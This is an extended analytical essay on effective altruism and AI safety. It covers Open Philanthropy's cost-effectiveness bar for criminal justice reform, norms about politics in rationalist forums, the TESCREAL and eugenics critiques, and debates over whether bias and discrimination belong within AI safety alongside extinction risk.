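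By 2019 the bar looked too low. Four years earlier, GiveWell had known of three charities that it thought did 5 to 10 times as much good per dollar as cash, and they could use about $145 million more between them. By the end of 2018 it had seven, at roughly 5 to 15 times cash, with room for $290 million. If those charities could absorb the next dollar, a grant had to beat them instead, and the bar rose to about 1,000x. Under the programme's formula, this cuts the acceptable prices by a factor of ten:

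| Bar | Most to pay per prison-year averted | Most to pay per jail-year averted | Prison-years a $1 million grant must avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | $500 | $1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000x | $50 | $100 | 20,000 |

Few grants could meet the higher standard. Open Philanthropy looked at 33 of its largest grants in US policy and scientific research for which staff had made a rough estimate. By those estimates, all 33 reached 100x, but only eight reached 1,000x, and more than half of the money in those eight went to one anti-malaria project. The true results were probably worse, because the staff who made the estimates already wanted to make the grants.

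In a 2020 interview quoted in Sempere's (2022) *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, Cockburn thought her team could show about 250x for its programme, against about 1,000x for GiveWell's charities. She suspected the real figure was closer to 1,000x, partly because the political moment was unusually good and partly because a year out of jail might be worth $250,000. The higher value for jail time wouldn't close the gap alone, because multiplying the value by 2.5 would only raise 250x to 625x, even if every grant had reduced jail time and none had reduced prison time.

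In November 2021 the programme became an independent organisation, Just Impact, under Cockburn and her colleague Jesse Rothman. Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, wrote that the main reason was that GiveWell's top charities could use large sums more cost-effectively than programmes for citizens of wealthy countries. They also praised the team for influencing other funders and contributing to some notable wins, and called the cause "important, valuable, and broadly underfunded". Open Philanthropy gave Just Impact about $50 million to spend over three and a half years, and five other donors committed another $39 million, according to *With More Donors on Board* (2021), a press report.

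Sempere, an outside critic, thought Open Philanthropy should have left sooner, since about half of its spending came after the 2019 post. Sempere also estimated what the money could buy in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. In the model for nationwide reform, Sempere assumed that a campaign costing $2 billion to $20 billion would have a 1% to 10% chance of cutting the prison population by 25% to 75%, 5 to 50 years earlier than would otherwise happen.

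| Use of the money | Central cost per QALY | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | $245 | $90 to $800 |
| Cash to very poor people | $690 | $160 to $2,700 |
| Campaign to close the Rikers Island jail | $837 | $200 to $19,000 |
| Nationwide prison reform | $8,160 | $1,300 to $290,000 |

Sempere first published an estimate of $76,000 per QALY for nationwide reform, calculated by averaging the cost per QALY across all the simulated outcomes. Readers objected that a few outcomes in which reform achieves almost nothing can greatly inflate that average. The corrected central figures divide the average cost by the average benefit, which avoids the problem. Per QALY, nationwide reform still costs about 33 times as much as nets, but the best local campaign costs only about 20% more than cash.

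Most of the models' inputs are guesses. Sempere let the harm of a year in prison range from a fifth of a healthy year to six healthy years, and the main models leave out savings to taxpayers and any effect on crime. A reply on the EA Forum, *Evaluating large scale movement building*, objected to counting QALYs at all, because the programme was trying to build a movement that would make later reforms cost-effective. That is a reasonable aim for a young programme, but it makes failure hard to recognise, since the benefits can always be expected a few years later.

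The ranking also depends on moral assumptions, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged. Someone who thinks Americans owe more to people their own government imprisons than to strangers abroad can accept every number here and still fund prison reform. The calculations also don't show that preventing extinction should come before fighting discrimination, because Open Philanthropy didn't put extinction risk on this scale. It dealt with future generations by dividing its money among several moral outlooks.

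The bar moved again in July 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the funder expected much more money in future and lowered its bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to 1,000x, or $100 for a year of healthy life. The funder also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Cockburn's 250x would still fall well short, though the units have changed a little since her time. The funder has no rule against helping people in rich countries, and Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gives housing policy in large American cities as an example of work there that may be worth funding.

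### Politics and clear thinking

One explanation Sempere considered for why Open Philanthropy took up prison reform was that it "flew too close to politics". On this account, people who join a political programme already believe in it and have little reason to look for evidence that somebody should replace them. Sempere added that the same is true of less political work, such as forecasting. Staff at Open Philanthropy gave more ordinary reasons for funding the cause, including their early estimates and the chance to learn.

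Sempere named this hypothesis after *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky that rationalists often cite to keep politics out of a discussion. Yudkowsky thought people evolved to treat political arguments as fights because their ancestors could die if their side lost. Once people pick a side, "arguments are soldiers", and admitting that an ally has made a bad argument feels like treason. Scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work may stop doing so when a question divides political parties.

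Yudkowsky's main example was a standard problem in AI. A machine must decide whether Nixon was a pacifist, given that Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon was both. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would teach logic with an example that distracts every student and makes Republicans feel unwelcome. He recommended using Louis XVI instead.

Yudkowsky asked for less in the essay than people often suppose. He said he was not asking anyone to be apolitical, and when a subject really is political, he wanted people to discuss it without gratuitous attacks on the other side. By that standard, an AI safety forum could discuss whether a lending program discriminates against Black applicants, as long as nobody used the discussion to sneer at conservatives. Some LessWrong members have also doubted that their community could avoid politics even if it wanted to. One of them observed that a group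 hoping to build AI around the values of all humanity needs a way to weigh people's values against each other, and that designing one is very close to designing a voting system.

The discussion of Witwicki's 2017 post on diversity contains an example of arguments as soldiers. She cited a study of open-source software which found that, among people new to a project, women had their code accepted more often than men when their sex was unknown, and less often when it was known. A critic replied that acceptance fell for both sexes once their sex was known, and that the two drops differed by about one percentage point, which might be chance. The critic was also tired of refuting studies one by one, since checking a study takes much longer than linking to one.

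Another sceptic of Witwicki's post had claimed that social psychology is biased towards the left. He then admitted that he had supported this with a blog post about a 53-page paper he hadn't read through, and that nobody had complained. He suspected that the forum checked evidence for left-wing conclusions more strictly than evidence against them. Someone else answered that most intellectual circles do the reverse. Either way, a forum can apply a neutral rule, such as "check the evidence", more strictly to one side. Keeping race and gender off the agenda would leave the existing habits in place and make them harder to point out.

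Critics say the present norms already work this way. Someone who has never experienced racism can easily see it as a distracting political topic, while for someone who has, it is a practical matter that affects whether they can do their job. In the 2020 debate, the respondent who favoured nets noticed that a mild comment asking effective altruists to examine their own biases had a score of minus five, although they wrote that the community normally welcomes self-criticism. One comment's early votes prove little, and the respondent thought graduates of prestigious universities would react much the same way anywhere.

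Loyalty to EA can also distort judgement. The sceptic who made the confession proposed team sports and group singing to create a shared identity just strong enough to outweigh race and gender. This might well make people friendlier to one another, but it would also give them a new group to defend when outsiders criticise EA.

### Neutral rules and the fear of capture

The same sceptic thought that community rules should say "don't be a jerk" rather than "don't be a sexist". He argued that a rule against sexism would apply only to sexists, while a rule against being a jerk would also cover someone who makes a huge public drama out of a minor remark. He thought members would accept the broader rule more readily, making it easier to enforce, because nobody could claim it as a weapon for their side.

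People who argued this feared that taking up other causes could split a movement. Another commenter described how some atheists had launched "Atheism Plus", which wanted all atheists to take up social justice. According to the commenter, many members resented it, the organisers blamed their resistance on misogyny, and the movement split. Participants also mentioned vicious fights over codes of conduct in open-source software, and calls within EA to disown Peter Singer. Some people also worry that such rules would restrict open inquiry into offensive ideas, or drive away conservatives whose support AI safety needs.

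A defender of diversity work replied that these cases are famous because they went wrong, and that ordinary companies and government agencies routinely adopt diversity policies without serious conflict. The sceptic accepted this but thought that movements end in mob behaviour and schisms more often than organisations do. This is plausible, since a company has managers who can settle a dispute and a movement usually doesn't, but a few remembered quarrels are poor evidence of how often it happens. Witwicki pointed out that doing nothing also has risks. The sceptic partly agreed, and supported careful work on diversity because it would leave people with less reason to push for careless work.

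A neutrally worded rule such as "Don't be a jerk" still requires somebody to decide who is being a jerk. If the moderators are mostly young men who enjoy blunt argument, they may see a woman who objects to a crude joke as the one causing trouble. A vague rule gives moderators more discretion than a precise one, so whichever group already runs the forum can apply it in its own favor. A rule can be precise without using any faction's vocabulary if it names the conduct, for instance by forbidding people to comment on a colleague's body or to proposition someone whose grant application they are judging. Such a rule applies to everyone, and members can follow it without agreeing on a theory of sexism.

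## The case that existential-risk thinking carries racial and gender politics of its own

Some critics think EA and AI safety would still have a problem with race and gender even if their members were representative of humanity and they enforced good rules of conduct. These critics object to the communities' ideas about what intelligence is, what kind of future to aim for, and which disasters would be worst. Their arguments mix historical claims about where these ideas came from, causal claims about why companies are trying to build more general AI, and moral claims about whose lives are neglected as a result of the ideas. Each kind of claim needs different evidence, and a critic who is right about the history of an idea can still be wrong about its morality.

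### Seven ideologies under one name

The best-known critics of this kind are Gebru and Torres, who published their paper on TESCREAL in *First Monday* in 2024. Torres, a philosopher, was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. In a public conversation with Torres, which Truthdig transcribed as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says she could easily avoid effective altruists until they were funding so much of AI that they were stopping her from doing her job.

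The acronym began as shorthand. Whenever the two mentioned Nick Bostrom, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, was close to the leading Cosmist, and had helped found longtermism. They had to give similar explanations for other people. Most of the dates below come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper section by section.

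| Ideology | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to move beyond human biology | Julian Huxley's essay of 1957; a movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Machines that improve themselves will soon leave people far behind | The word dates from 1991 |
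| Cosmism | Our successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010, after a Russian movement of the 19th century |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI | LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good | CEA, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority | The word dates from 2017 |

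According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), Gebru and Torres think the seven ideologies share ancestors and members and expect either paradise or apocalypse. They also think that followers of these ideologies hold discriminatory attitudes and that billionaires have given the ideologies great influence.

There is good evidence that leaders belonged to several of these groups, but much weaker evidence that ordinary members did. Bostrom moved among most of them, and his Oxford institute shared offices with CEA. But someone who gives a tenth of their salary to buy malaria nets is an effective altruist, and may never have heard of Cosmism. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* likens the TESCREAL label to the stereotype that all Scots are mean with money, because it reduces a varied set of ideas to one caricature.

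The seven ideologies also have followers who bitterly oppose each other. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone and wants to stop its development, while the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether a label that covers both men is informative, but accepts that they share some assumptions. Torres thinks those assumptions matter more than the disagreement. Torres says both camps hope for a future of immortal, digital, space-faring minds, and mainly disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone first.

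### The line back to eugenics

Eugenics began with Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that talent is inherited and that carefully chosen marriages over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word in 1883. Eugenicists wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used its programme as a model.

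Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first tried to improve the population over generations by controlling who had children with whom. The second began when genetic engineering made it possible, at least in theory, to improve people within a single generation. Julian Huxley, a biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, links the two. He hoped that control over heredity would let the human species transcend itself. The Extropians took up this hope in the late 1980s, and Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Goertzel were all once part of their circle. Yudkowsky and Bostrom later originated much of the thinking on existential risk, and Goertzel helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

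The historical claim is strong as far as transhumanism, and others have traced the same line, including the theologian Oliver Dürr in *Transhumanism*. It is also fairly strong for the founders of AI safety, since Bostrom set up the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998, four years before publishing his first definition of existential risk. But effective altruism has other origins, in Singer's argument about famine and in charity evaluation. Gebru herself said in the Truthdig conversation that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists don't have to be transhumanists. She thought all seven groups shared an urge to maximise some quantity of value.

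Torres also links EA to eugenics through disability. In the 1980s Singer co-wrote *Should the Baby Live?*, which defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. Many disabled people consider this eugenic in spirit. This is a serious objection to Singer's ethics, but it doesn't connect EA to Huxley or the Extropians.

A common reply is that arguments from ancestry commit the genetic fallacy, which is judging an idea by its origin. Galton also did pioneering work on correlation and regression, and people don't reject statistics because of his eugenics. Bristow and colleagues report that some people in AI ethics think the TESCREAL ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. That conclusion would not follow if its only basis were Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society, which has no bearing on whether a machine will pursue goals its makers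 never intended.

Gebru and Torres's better argument is that the old attitudes are still present. Modern transhumanists answer that they want enhancement to be a free choice, whereas the eugenicists used force. Torres replies that such a programme would restrict freedom in practice. For example, if most children in a school had genetic enhancements, parents who would rather refuse them might feel that competition left them no choice.

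One effective altruist who defended longtermism on the EA Forum called it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics, but acknowledged that some transhumanist ideas are close to worrying ones and overlap with those of openly racist groups, and that transhumanists have worked hard to distance themselves for that reason. The writer was following the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, who argued in his 2017 post *Yes, We Have Noticed the Skulls* that rationalists had condemned the obvious faults of their own movement from the start. It is better for these communities to notice such dangers than to miss them, but noticing them doesn't show that they have avoided them.

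### The role of IQ

Much of the argument that eugenicist attitudes survive rests on intelligence testing. Gebru and Torres trace what they call an obsession with IQ back to the first eugenicists, and point to approving references to Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), which is notorious for its claims about race and IQ. They also quote Cremer's description of an internal EA system for scoring people, which subtracted points for an IQ of 100 and added them only for an IQ above 120. Torres has published 1996 messages from the Extropians' mailing list in which leading members ranked races by intelligence, while others worried that the press would call the movement racist or neo-Nazi. Bostrom's 1990s email came from the same circle.

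The first book on AGI, which Goertzel co-edited in 2007, provides a more direct link to AI. Vrye Weekblad (2024) reports that one contributor quoted the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, who wrote about differences in IQ scores between racial groups and held that a single, biologically based and highly heritable factor underlies all mental abilities. Some contributors complained that controversy over *The Bell Curve* had made general intelligence an unpopular subject.

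This shows that some of the people who named AGI borrowed from a contested branch of psychology, but not that building AGI depends on it. An engineer doesn't need a theory of why people differ in IQ, let alone why racial groups might, to work on a single program that can translate letters, write software and plan a delivery route.

Judging how common racist attitudes are today is harder. Torres says they "pop up everywhere" once you start looking, but almost any group of thousands of people who write constantly online will include some who have made offensive remarks. Showing that such attitudes are unusually common would require a survey comparing members with similar people outside, such as graduates of the same universities. The quotations do show that prominent people held these views, sometimes without losing their standing.

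### Paradise, doom and the race to build AGI

Gebru and Torres compare the seven ideologies to a religion with a heaven and a hell. Pearce looked forward to "paradise engineering throughout the universe" and the futurist Ray Kurzweil to the end of illness. Bostrom, by contrast, wrote in *Superintelligence* that doom would be the default outcome of AI with the wrong goals. In Gebru and Torres's view, the hope of paradise gives companies a reason to build AGI, and the fear of doom gives them a reason to say that careful people like themselves should build it first.

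This describes some of the industry well. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic presented their companies as safer builders of a dangerous technology. It doesn't describe Yudkowsky, who has said that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centres to prevent AGI.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but thinks these ideologies are just as integral to driving the AI race. Globaia's figures support this for the early years. DeepMind's founders got money from the investor Peter Thiel after a 2010 conference on the singularity. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Bankman-Fried's companies put $500 million into Anthropic, most of what it raised in its first year.

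Believers therefore helped to start several leading labs at a time when many investors wouldn't have. Their beliefs explain less of the race since then, because Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly grew to $10 billion in 2023, and a company can seek a share of that market without its leaders believing in digital immortality. The ambition also predates the organised movement, since the researchers who named artificial intelligence in 1955 already wanted machines capable of the most advanced human thought.

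Torres's more recent essays, including *Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult* (December 2025), concentrate on money and conduct. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) warns that Anthropic's stock-market flotation would bring billions of dollars to EA. In it, Torres accuses the movement's leaders of preaching modesty while Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA, bought an $18.5 million country house near Oxford. Torres also says that a whistleblower described a $10 million promotion budget for a book by William MacAskill, one of EA's founders. If Torres is right, the leaders were hypocritical, which matters for whether to trust them with more money but is not evidence for or against a link with eugenics.

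Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should stop trying to build AGI and instead make systems with well-defined uses. An engineer can test a program for reading X-rays by giving it X-rays, but nobody can list what to test a machine on if it is supposed to do any task. Meta advertised its model Galactica in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and more, then withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres add that such systems need huge datasets that no one checks properly. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a set of five billion images used to train popular image generators. The harms fall heavily on people with little power, such as the Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's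 filters.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Many people in AI safety are unconvinced that their ideas descend from eugenics but still agree that a machine with no defined purpose is hard to test. They usually answer that developers can at least test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it will help someone make a weapon. Such tests catch some problems but can't show that the system is safe, so the two sides are closer on this point than their dispute over eugenics suggests.

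### Whose values define a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp (2021) made a narrower criticism from inside the field in *Democratising Risk*. Both worked at existential-risk institutes, Cremer at Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge, and they wanted more research on human extinction. They criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the total well-being in the universe, including by bringing more happy people into existence. Strong longtermism is the view that the best action is often whichever has the best expected effect on the far future.

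An expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. One low estimate puts the number of people who could live in the future at 10¹⁶ if humanity stays on Earth. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives

By this reckoning, a tiny reduction in risk is worth more than a programme certain to save 50 million people today. Bostrom has also suggested that 10⁵⁸ happy digital minds might exist in the future, which makes the advantage vastly greater. Cremer and Kemp feared that someone could use such calculations to justify sacrificing the living. They noted that scholars in the field usually respond that the danger from AI this century is large enough to justify action without relying on tiny probabilities. That response works if the estimates are sound, but it also makes longtermism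 unnecessary, because a risk of several per cent this century threatens people alive now.

They objected mainly to how Bostrom defines existential risk. His definition covers any risk that threatens extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of life's potential for desirable development. This includes failure to reach "technological maturity", a state close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. If people lived in equality and comfort for the next billion years without any major new technology, many would think it a splendid outcome, but Bostrom's definition would class it as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

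The philosopher Toby Ord gives a more neutral definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where an existential risk threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord wants humanity to make itself safe and then decide what its potential is, through a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp answered that nobody can identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is. Ord has a partial defence, since people often save money before deciding what to spend it on, and an asteroid would destroy almost every future anyone wants. But the defence weakens when a safety measure would itself rule out a good future. Bostrom has discussed fitting everyone with a tag that carries cameras and microphones, which officials would monitor to stop lone inventors from destroying civilisation. Groups that the police already watch closely have good reason to want a say in whether such monitoring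 counts as safety.

Cremer and Kemp therefore recommended studying the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of different futures. They showed convincingly that the best-known definitions contain moral judgements. They were also right that those judgements are unusual. A 2007 survey of 760 transhumanists found that 90% were men, with a median age in the early thirties. As Cremer and Kemp acknowledged, that doesn't make the judgements wrong.

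Their criticism that scholars of existential risk rarely considered halting dangerous technology is now dated, since the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in its 2023 letter.

### A democratic remedy, and its reception

Cremer and Kemp wanted ordinary people to help decide which risks to take, since everyone bears the risk of a global catastrophe. They proposed surveys, citizens' assemblies on policies to reduce risk, and a more diverse field. Some scholars of existential risk have since called, in a Statement on Pluralism, for more varied methods.

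The case for giving the public a say in existential risk relied partly on Hong and Page's theorem that diverse groups outperform able ones, which can't support a claim about real assemblies. The historical evidence was better: democracies tend to prevent famines and seem to make war less likely, and voters are usually more cautious than their governments about nuclear weapons. The strongest argument was that experts who propose to gamble with other people's lives should ask those people first, whether or not this makes decisions more accurate. The practical difficulty is deciding whom to ask, since a British assembly can't consent on behalf of people in Bangladesh, and future people can't be consulted.

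When the paper came out, Cremer said that writing it was the most emotionally draining work she and her co-author had ever done. The published text was the 28th version, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. Cremer said that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over the paper, and that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She and her co-author didn't know whether that fear was justified. Other effective altruists had engaged generously with the draft, and several privately thanked the pair for saying what they wouldn't dare to say themselves. MacAskill replied publicly that it pained him to hear about the pair's experience, and offered to fund serious criticism of EA and longtermism.

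This is one side's account of private conversations. If it is accurate, scholars were censoring each other on behalf of donors who may never have asked them to, which can easily happen in a field with so few donors.

### Whose world is ending?

Feminist and decolonial critics ask who is included in the "humanity" that everyone wants to save. In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) ask whose world popular and academic writers on extinction and ecological collapse expect to end. They describe this literature as a set of white apocalyptic visions and contrast it with futures that Black, Indigenous and other writers of colour have imagined. *Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a related criticism of AI safety, using the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that the supposedly universal "Man" excludes Black people.

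Many peoples have already seen their world end. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, an essay from the climate justice movement, describes today's global civilisation as built "on the literal ashes of other civilizations". In *The Future of Life Open Letter*, the Cambridge researchers Eleanor Drage and McInerney mention the Indigenous scholar Grace Dillon, who has written about communities that have already lived through an apocalypse. They contrast this with Bostrom, whom they accuse of treating genocide as insignificant. Bostrom described catastrophes that don't alter humanity's long-term fate as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

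In these arguments "world" means a people's language, land and way of life, while "extinction" means the death of everyone. Someone can mourn the loss of a world and also work to prevent extinction. But the usual definitions of existential risk also include the permanent loss of a future even if everybody survives, and colonised peoples have suffered something like that. A longtermist can answer that the rest of humanity survived those losses and might still achieve great things, while nobody recovers from extinction. That explains why extinction is worse, but it doesn't justify calling genocide a ripple.

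McInerney doesn't accuse longtermists in general of believing in eugenics, but she thinks that people who want humanity's intelligence to keep rising should ask themselves why, given that eugenicists wanted the same thing. She and Drage work closely with existential-risk researchers at Cambridge and want the two fields to cooperate.

These critics offer much less evidence about gender than about race. Mostly they describe who takes part. Drage, for example, recalls photographs of early Future of Life Institute conferences with some 17 white men on stage. Gebru comes closer to criticising the ideas when she says rationalists treat emotion as a defect and want people to think like robots. Torres's example is Yudkowsky's argument that one person suffering 50 years of torture is better than an unimaginably large number of people each getting an eyelash in the eye. Feminist philosophers have long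 objected to accounts of reason that treat feeling as weak and feminine. But Yudkowsky's kind of arithmetic has many female supporters and many male critics who find it monstrous, so the example illustrates utilitarianism more than anything about gender.

Drage and McInerney point out that journalists listened eagerly when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and spoke about the dangers of AI, although women of colour had been raising several of the same concerns for years. A group of women and non-binary researchers wrote an open letter asking reporters to treat them as experts too. Hinton's fame explains some of the difference, but most famous computer scientists have been men.

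### Extinction and the global poor

Effective altruists often reply that extinction would kill everyone, including the marginalised. Most people alive today are not white, and most of their descendants would not be either, so preventing extinction would benefit people of colour enormously. One forum member who made this argument found it odd to call longtermists racist when their work would do more for people of colour than most philanthropy does.

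Another member, who didn't think longtermism was racist, replied with two hypothetical cases. In one, rich and mostly white people survive a catastrophe in bunkers and rebuild. In the other, governments do enough about climate change to save the species but leave much of the Global South in ruins. Both count as successes if the only aim is to avoid extinction. The first member objected that no longtermist has done anything like this. That is a fair answer to a charge of racism, but the examples still show why it matters who helps decide between ways of surviving.

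Critics often quote the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, in which he suggested that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country may matter more because rich countries produce more innovation. Effective altruists who work on poverty reply that other things are far from equal, since saving a life in a poor country costs much less. This reply supports sending money to poor countries today, but it does not address what offends people, Beckstead's premise that a person's life can be worth more because of the economy around them.

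The most concrete complaint is that longtermism has drawn people and money away from the global poor. Some effective altruists did move from global health to AI and other risks to the long-run future. But the movement has not abandoned poverty, since its largest funder still gives large sums to the charities that GiveWell recommends. Defenders add that almost no other philanthropists focus only on the global poor, so if moving money to other causes is racist, the charge would apply to nearly everyone.

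Whether donors wronged anyone by moving money from malaria nets to AI safety depends on how much future people count. If they count equally with the living, and AI safety work lowers the risk of extinction, it may help far more people in Africa and Asia than the shift leaves without help. If the living have a stronger claim, a child who dies of malaria because a donor switched to AI has lost out for the sake of people who may never exist. Philosophers have argued over this for decades without settling it, and donors' choices already affect families who depend on the nets.

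## Whether discrimination should count as an AI safety problem

Bank software that wrongly turns down Black applicants harms people, and so would a machine that escaped human control. Whether both count as AI safety problems influences which dangers companies test for, which research funders support and what government safety institutes work on. Some leading figures rank extinction far above bias. Some critics reply that racism is itself a catastrophe, and other researchers want one field to study both.

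### Ranking extinction above bias

In June 2023 the news programme Democracy Now! hosted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark, and Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against racism and sexism in AI. When the interviewer raised dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark answered that extinction was not far off, and that once it happened "all these other issues cease to even matter".

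Hinton made a similar comparison that year, when Rolling Stone asked him about the risks Gebru had described in a paper shortly before she left Google. He thought that machines replacing people as the most intelligent beings was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, quotes both men but leaves out the rest of Hinton's sentence, in which he added that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. At another event, reported by InnovationLeader, he put them first on a list of six concerns about AI.

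Tegmark is right that extinction would end every other problem, but those problems include malaria and war, and few people conclude that doctors should abandon medicine for AI safety. How much attention extinction deserves depends on how likely it is and how far additional work would reduce the danger. Ranking harms by severity also doesn't determine which ones belong to the field. Aviation safety covers passengers hurt in turbulence as well as crashes, although a crash is far worse. Someone can therefore share Hinton's ranking and still count discrimination as a smaller safety problem.

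Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, objected to Hinton's priorities in an interview with Fortune (2023). She was upset that he hadn't spoken out during his decade of influence at Google, especially after Gebru's departure. She called it "a privilege" that he could skip over the discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography already hurting people. This is a serious criticism of Hinton's record, but he could still be right about the size of the future danger.

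### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They worried that discussion of future catastrophe was crowding out discussion of present risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes the line and responds to it.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues break down the worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Such talk would first have to cause something, such as more hype and investment, which would then have to draw attention away from those harms. They doubt the first step. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. They accept that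 technology executives who resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but question whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

The best direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

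One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

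If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, those who read about extinction should be less worried about those harms. The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines on readers' ratings of present harms. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference.

| What people rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
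|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates suggests that the headlines distract people from present harms. It narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

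The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people forget about bias. Like the evidence Häggström cites, they are much weaker evidence about institutions. A parliament has time for only a few bills, so it may have to choose between dangers that a participant can rate equally high. Reading five headlines is also very little exposure compared with years of lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions, and lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the open questions.

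### Racism as a catastrophe

In an argument published in November 2026, Silva and Oduro reject the ranking that puts racism below catastrophe. They start from Sylvia Wynter's history of the idea of the human. In Wynter's account, Christian Europe defined people by contrast with God and the supernatural. As the West became more secular, it replaced this contrast with one between humans and supposed subhumans, which it used to justify slavery and colonial rule. The model human, whom Wynter calls "Man", was a white, middle-class Western man. She thinks this figure still stands in for everybody, so protecting his interests looks like protecting humanity.

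Silva and Oduro believe the usual scope of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose as mere bias. They accept Gebru and Torres's account of AI safety's roots in eugenics, and think it explains why the field leaves racism out. They also argue more directly that anti-Black racism is catastrophic by any reasonable measure, because it reorganised labour, land, money and knowledge across the world for the benefit of a small elite, and still kills people.

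The historical claim is hard to deny, since the slave trade and colonial conquest killed millions of people. It is less clear that AI systems that discriminate today are also catastrophic. Hospital software that refers too few Black patients for extra care, one of Silva and Oduro's examples, does serious harm, but it adds to a much older injustice. To show that AI is part of the catastrophe, Silva and Oduro would need to estimate how much worse such systems make it.

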